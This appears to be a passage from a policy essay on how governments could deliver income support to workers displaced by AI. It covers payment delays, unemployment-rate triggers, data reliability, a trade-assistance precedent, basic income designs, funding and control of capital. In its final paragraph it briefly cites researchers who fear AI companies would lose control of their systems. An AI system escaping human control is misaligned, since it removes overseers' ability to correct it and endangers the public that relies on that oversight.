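A payment lag nine times as long causes 81 times as much total waiting time, because more people are waiting and each has waited longer. For comparison, the United States lost an average of about 350,000 jobs a month in the recession that began in 2007, and roughly 800,000 a month at its worst.

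The model assumes that nobody finds new work, that there is no back pay, and that payments, once they start, reach everyone at once and replace the whole wage. It also ignores existing benefits. If a third of displaced workers got half their old wage from unemployment insurance throughout the nine months, the nine-month figure would fall by a sixth, to about $68 billion.

Waiting time for individual claims adds a separate cost for as long as the programme runs. If each new claimant waits a month, workers miss another $2 billion every month. After three years and five months, the total missed would exceed the cost of starting the programme nine months late.

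In a fast takeoff, job losses would probably accelerate. If the number of people losing work each month starts at zero and rises steadily, total missed wages grow with the cube of the delay in payments, so a delay nine times as long means 729 times as much in missed wages. But the early totals would be smaller, so a government might see little reason to act quickly when doing so would help most.

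### Programmes that expand automatically

OpenAI's plan, summarised in its April 2026 *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, tries to remove part of the delay in advance. The government would first make sure that programmes such as unemployment insurance, food stamps and Social Security work at scale. It would then define extra support, including cash, training and wage insurance, that expands automatically when disruption from AI passes set thresholds.

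It makes sense to repair the unemployment systems before adding a trigger, because a trigger can do little if it sends millions of people to 53 systems that can't process their claims. In 2020, some of these systems couldn't even calculate a share of former wages and had to add a flat $600 instead. But repairing them is most of the work, and the summary doesn't explain how to do it or how long it would take.

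The thresholds don't exist yet either. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants in August for 14 projects, which share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. In one, a commission run by the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will link signs of disruption to sets of policies. In another, the Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance" that pays out when an occupation changes broadly, and will identify the laws and technical changes it needs. The projects last six months and report in 2027, the year the AI Futures Project expects the superhuman AI researcher.

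The threshold for triggering payments can matter more than the speed of payment. Suppose unemployment starts at 4.4% of a labour force of 170 million, and 500,000 more people become unemployed each month and keep looking for work. The rate then rises by about 0.29 percentage points a month. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 that the government should automatically send people money when the three-month average of unemployment rises half a point above its low of the past year. That would happen in the third month. If the data took a week and payment took two, the money would arrive after about 3¾ months. By then, workers would have missed about $14 billion in wages.

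America's Extended Benefits programme, which gives unemployed people extra weeks of support, already has a slower trigger. One of its tests, which states can choose to use, requires unemployment to average at least 6.5% over three months. In this example, unemployment would reach that level in the ninth month. A payment with the same threshold would arrive after nearly 10 months, by which time workers would have missed about $95 billion.

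The programme's standard test might never be met. It counts only people drawing regular unemployment benefits, who must make up at least 5% of insured workers. Those benefits last up to 26 weeks in most states, so with 500,000 new claimants a month, the number of new claimants still drawing benefits would level off after six months at about 3 million, or 2% of insured workers, as people ran out of benefits as fast as others joined. Adding the normal rate of a little over 1% gives a total of about 3%. The official rate would then stay stable while the number of people with no income and no benefits kept growing.

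A more sensitive trigger will sometimes go off by mistake. The rise in unemployment crossed Sahm's threshold in the summer of 2024, and no recession followed. A government could limit the cost of unnecessary payments by starting with a small amount and increasing it if the next figures were also bad.

### Who measures the damage

A trigger needs timely figures that people trust. Weekly unemployment claims come out within days, and the monthly jobs report within a few weeks. The fullest American count of jobs and wages, which relies on employers' insurance records, takes about five months. When statisticians checked the monthly estimate for March 2025 against such records, they found it was too high by roughly 900,000 jobs.

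Sometimes the figures don't arrive. The federal government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 prevented the October household survey, so there is no unemployment rate for that month. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. If a bad number automatically released tens of billions of dollars, politicians would have a stronger motive to interfere with it. A law could reduce these risks by using several measures, including some from the states, and by specifying a default if one is missing.

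Measuring how much unemployment AI causes is much harder. In March 2025 New York began asking firms that announce mass layoffs whether AI or automation had contributed. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that none of about 160 companies had said yes. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted nearly 55,000 American job cuts in 2025 that employers publicly attributed to AI. Companies may blame AI to impress investors or keep quiet about it to avoid criticism, so neither number is a good basis for paying people.

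*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) suggests using models to predict which occupations AI will soon automate, and phasing in payments for those workers beforehand so that governments don't have to wait for the data. But governments would then have to base benefit rules on predictions, and the AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts three times this year.

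### What happened when workers had to prove the cause

The United States has already tried paying people according to why they lost their jobs. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962, offered income support and retraining to workers displaced by imports. The original test was so strict that the government approved no workers until 1969. In 1974, Congress relaxed it to require only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs.

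Workers, or someone acting for them, still had to petition the Labor Department, whose investigators looked into each workplace. The economist Benjamin Hyman found that some investigators approved petitions much more readily than others, so a group's chances depended partly on which investigator handled its petition. Those who were approved did much better over the next decade, so workers who were wrongly turned down lost a great deal. The programme also stayed small. In areas hit by Chinese imports, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that the resulting rise in disability insurance payments was more than 30 times the rise in trade assistance. The department's authority to approve new groups lapsed in July 2022.

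Proving that AI took a job would be even harder than proving that imports did, because customs agencies record imports, but nobody records when a firm gives a clerk's work to software. The firm might also have lost sales, moved the work abroad and bought an AI system in the same year, which would make it hard to tell which of these caused the layoff.

*Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, from the American policy institute Searchlight, supports the idea of safety nets for everyone in OpenAI's plan but objects to extra help for "industry-specific displacement", which it likens to the old trade programme. Searchlight wants Congress to expand unemployment and re-employment programmes for all workers, whether or not they can show that AI caused their job loss. The case for this is strong on administrative grounds alone, because the government can use evidence about AI to decide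 when to spend more overall and still pay everyone who loses a job on the same terms.

### Starting small and practising

The economist Anton Korinek has proposed a "seed" basic income, a payment that starts very small and grows if AI reduces what people can earn from work. The government would build the register and payment channel while little money was at stake, so in an emergency it would only have to change the amount, much as Alaska added $200 to its dividend in 2026.

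Paying each of America's 340 million people $10 a month would cost about $41 billion a year. That is half the wages missed in a nine-month delay, and the money goes to people rather than being lost. But $10 may be too little to get people without bank accounts to come forward. Parents have been slow to claim even the $1,000 available through Trump Accounts, so the government would have to send the money automatically wherever its records allowed.

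Raising a small universal payment is less useful early on, when only a few people have lost their jobs. In the ninth month of the example, 4.5 million displaced workers have lost $18 billion a month in wages. Raising the universal payment to $1,000 would cost $340 billion a month and still replace only a quarter of each lost wage. The government could recover some of that through taxes the next year, but it would first have to raise or borrow the full amount. It might do better to send an extra payment to people who have lost work, using the accounts set up for the universal payment, and to raise the universal amount only as displacement spreads.

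The payment also needs a rule for how it grows. Growiec and colleagues warn that a fixed sum would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy, as Iran's did because of inflation, and they favour linking it to income from capital. Politicians could still abandon a good rule, as Alaska's did with the state's dividend formula.

A cheaper option is to keep a register of people's account details and practise using it. The United States already tests its emergency alerts, and in October 2023 it sent a test message to nearly every mobile phone in the country. In a payment drill, the government would send everyone a small sum on an unannounced date and publish the share of people it had reached after a week, a month and six months. At $5 a person, a drill would cost $1.7 billion. Staff could then spend the rest of the year finding the people who had not been paid.

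Germany's payment mechanism still lacks most residents' account numbers. The drill matters as well as the register because a drill would give people a reason to send their numbers in before an emergency.

Few governments seem to be preparing in any of these ways. Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on sharing AI's benefits, says in *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* that governments have no plan for large-scale displacement and that few policymakers are developing specific responses.

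### AI as a source of administrative capacity

Optimists can answer that AI will solve the problem it creates, because caseworkers, programmers and call-centre staff all do white-collar work. If AI can automate all such work by 2028, a benefits agency could run as many competent AI workers as it could afford, when it needed them.

Agencies have begun to use AI, with mixed results. In 2025 the US Social Security Administration put an AI agent on its national phone line and reported much shorter waits, although its headline average counted people who accepted a callback as not having waited. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses AI to sort up to 25,000 letters a day and pick out people who urgently need help, a task that used to take weeks. But The Guardian reported in January 2025 that the department had dropped at least half a dozen other AI prototypes, partly because it struggled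 to make them reliable and ready for wider use. In January 2026 the British government said Anthropic would help build an assistant to guide jobseekers to training and support.

In a 2025 study, Georgetown University researchers tested whether AI models could explain American benefit rules and turn them into computer code. The answers were often incomplete or out of date, and the code was not good enough to use without human help. Newer models are much better at programming, so this result probably understates what an agency could do now. Adoption may be the slower part, because government departments have to buy a system, secure it and test it on real cases. The IRS would have to do this with about a quarter fewer staff than at the start of 2025.

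Much of the delay in earlier programmes came from things that AI can't supply.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still hold it up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify people | Matching names across registers | Legal permission to share the records |
| Decide who is eligible | Writing and testing the software | A law that sets the rules, and facts nobody has recorded |
| Enrol them | Guiding people through a claim in any language | People with no documents or phone, or who distrust the message |
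| Pay them | Tracing failed payments | Missing account numbers, cash for people without accounts |
| Correct errors | Sorting complaints, gathering evidence, drafting decisions | Someone with the authority to overturn a decision |

The Treasury needed new rules to open 60 million Trump Accounts, and Germany's tax office needs bank account numbers to pay people. AI could have shortened the weeks Japan spent checking forms by hand, and it might have cleared much of California's backlog of 1.6 million claims.

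Criminals can use the same tools. They stole more than $100 billion from American unemployment insurance, mostly before generative AI was available, and they can now produce convincing fake documents, faces and voices cheaply. An agency that uses AI to approve claims faster may also approve false ones faster, unless it can check identities against something hard to fake. In-person checks are the obvious fallback, but they require local offices and staff.

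Automation also risks producing mistakes faster. Robodebt greatly increased the number of reviews by removing the work that made them accurate. A good AI system could instead investigate every case as thoroughly as a careful official would, but whether governments used it that way would depend on their goals.

### Whether the money would be there

Fast delivery only helps if governments have the money to pay, and in the first year they probably would. In the example, a nine-month delay leaves $81 billion of lost wages unreplaced, less than a third of what the United States borrowed for its first stimulus round. Replacing lost wages indefinitely would be harder to fund. After three years at the same rate of job loss, 18 million people would need $864 billion a year, about a sixth of federal revenue in 2025, and many of them would have stopped paying income tax.

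Nayebi is optimistic about raising such sums. The paper models a basic income of $12,000 a year for each American adult, costing 11% of GDP and funded entirely from AI profits. Nayebi calculates that this would require AI to be about five to six times as productive as earlier automation. AI would reach that level by about 2028 if its productivity doubled every year, or around 2052 if it doubled every decade. If the public's share of AI profits rose from about 15% to a third, AI would need to be only about three times as productive as earlier automation.

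The first of those results can't be right. In the model, the state receives a share Θ of capital income and loses a fraction *c* of it to costs. If capital income makes up a share *R* of the economy, a basic income that costs 11% of GDP requires

Θ × (1 − *c*) × *R* = 0.11

Nayebi sets Θ at 0.145 and, in the lower-cost case, *c* at 0.5. *R* then has to be 1.52, so capital would have to earn 152% of everything the economy produces, which is impossible at any level of AI productivity. With a public share of one third, *R* has to be only 0.66, which is possible in an economy where machines do most of the work. So on Nayebi's assumptions, better AI could pay for a full basic income only if governments also took a much larger share of the profits.

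Taking that share would be difficult. Growiec and colleagues expect most income eventually to go to the owners of physical capital such as computer chips and robots, and argue that only policies aimed at this capital would reduce inequality for long. A tax on the use of AI models might help at first, but they expect it to lose its effect as software becomes abundant. Capital also moves abroad far more easily than workers, so they think taxing it would often require countries to cooperate. Land and energy use are harder to hide or move, but Growiec and colleagues doubt that taxing them would be enough.

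Members of the AI Futures Project have proposed capping the number of robots and chips, auctioning permits to build them, and sharing the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". Owners would pay before building, which would make the charge harder to avoid. Governments would still need a register of recipients and a way to pay them.

### Who controls the capital

A more serious doubt is whether governments would keep paying people whose work no longer mattered to the economy. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the machines that produce the income. A basic income gives the least, because citizens can influence the machines only by voting. A public wealth fund gives more, because the state can act as a shareholder, and giving people their own shares gives more still. For the most control, Trammell and Ho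 imagine each citizen holding a switch that could shut down some machines, much as workers can now strike.

Democracy and the welfare state may have grown partly because rulers needed workers, so both could weaken if AI replaces human labour. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic. Every rich country already supports large numbers of people whose labour isn't considered valuable, above all the elderly, and that could continue. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because today's pensioners paid taxes for decades and have working children who vote.

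The political stability of a basic income is a problem over decades more than months, and a displaced worker needs rent money long before then. Judging by Mongolia's coal shares, owning shares would not have helped that worker much either. Immediate support and long-term stability may need separate programmes, with cash payments first and share ownership built up alongside them.

### Politics and borders

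In March 2020 Congress passed a large relief law within weeks, because almost everyone was in trouble at once and nobody blamed them for it. AI may put translators out of work one year and accountants the next, which would create less urgency. Even in a deep recession, help can stop while people still need it. In the summer of 2010, Congress let extended unemployment benefits lapse for about seven weeks, and some 2.5 million people lost payments. Automatic triggers mainly address this kind of delay, although a legislature can always repeal them.

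For most of the world, the profits from AI will arise abroad. The Philippines employs well over a million people in call centres and other outsourced office work, much of it for American clients. If AI replaced them, the gains would go largely to foreign companies that the Philippine government can't easily tax. In Growiec and colleagues' model, when foreigners own the capital and the AI, inequality within a country can fall while its people as a whole have less to spend. One proposal they describe would base companies' contributions to a public fund on their sales in each country, giving governments like the Philippines' some claim on the profits.

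### Where delivery would be the tightest limit

Which obstacle comes first depends on how quickly people lose their income, what sort of payment the government has promised and where they live.

| Scenario | Tightest limit |
| --- | --- |
| Job losses spread over 10 years or more in a rich country | Politics, then revenue |
| Sudden losses in a rich country, flat payment agreed | Delivery for people missing from the files, and little delay for the rest |
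| Sudden losses in a rich country, payment tied to lost wages | Delivery |
| Sudden losses, with AI profits beyond the reach of taxes | Borrowing for the first year or so, then revenue |
| A poor country loses outsourced work to foreign AI | Revenue and borders, then delivery |
| A global fund has the money | Delivery |

Delivery is the main constraint when the need is sudden and the money is available. Even then, a government with good records could send most people a flat sum within weeks, though people missing from those records would wait longer. Replacing individual wages is harder because officials need up-to-date information about each person's earnings and work. In 2020, Britain had this only for people on a payroll.

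Slowing AI down would ease all of these limits. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, because they fear companies would lose control of the systems they build. A one-year pause would also give governments enough time to collect account numbers, run a payment drill and find some of the people the drill missed.
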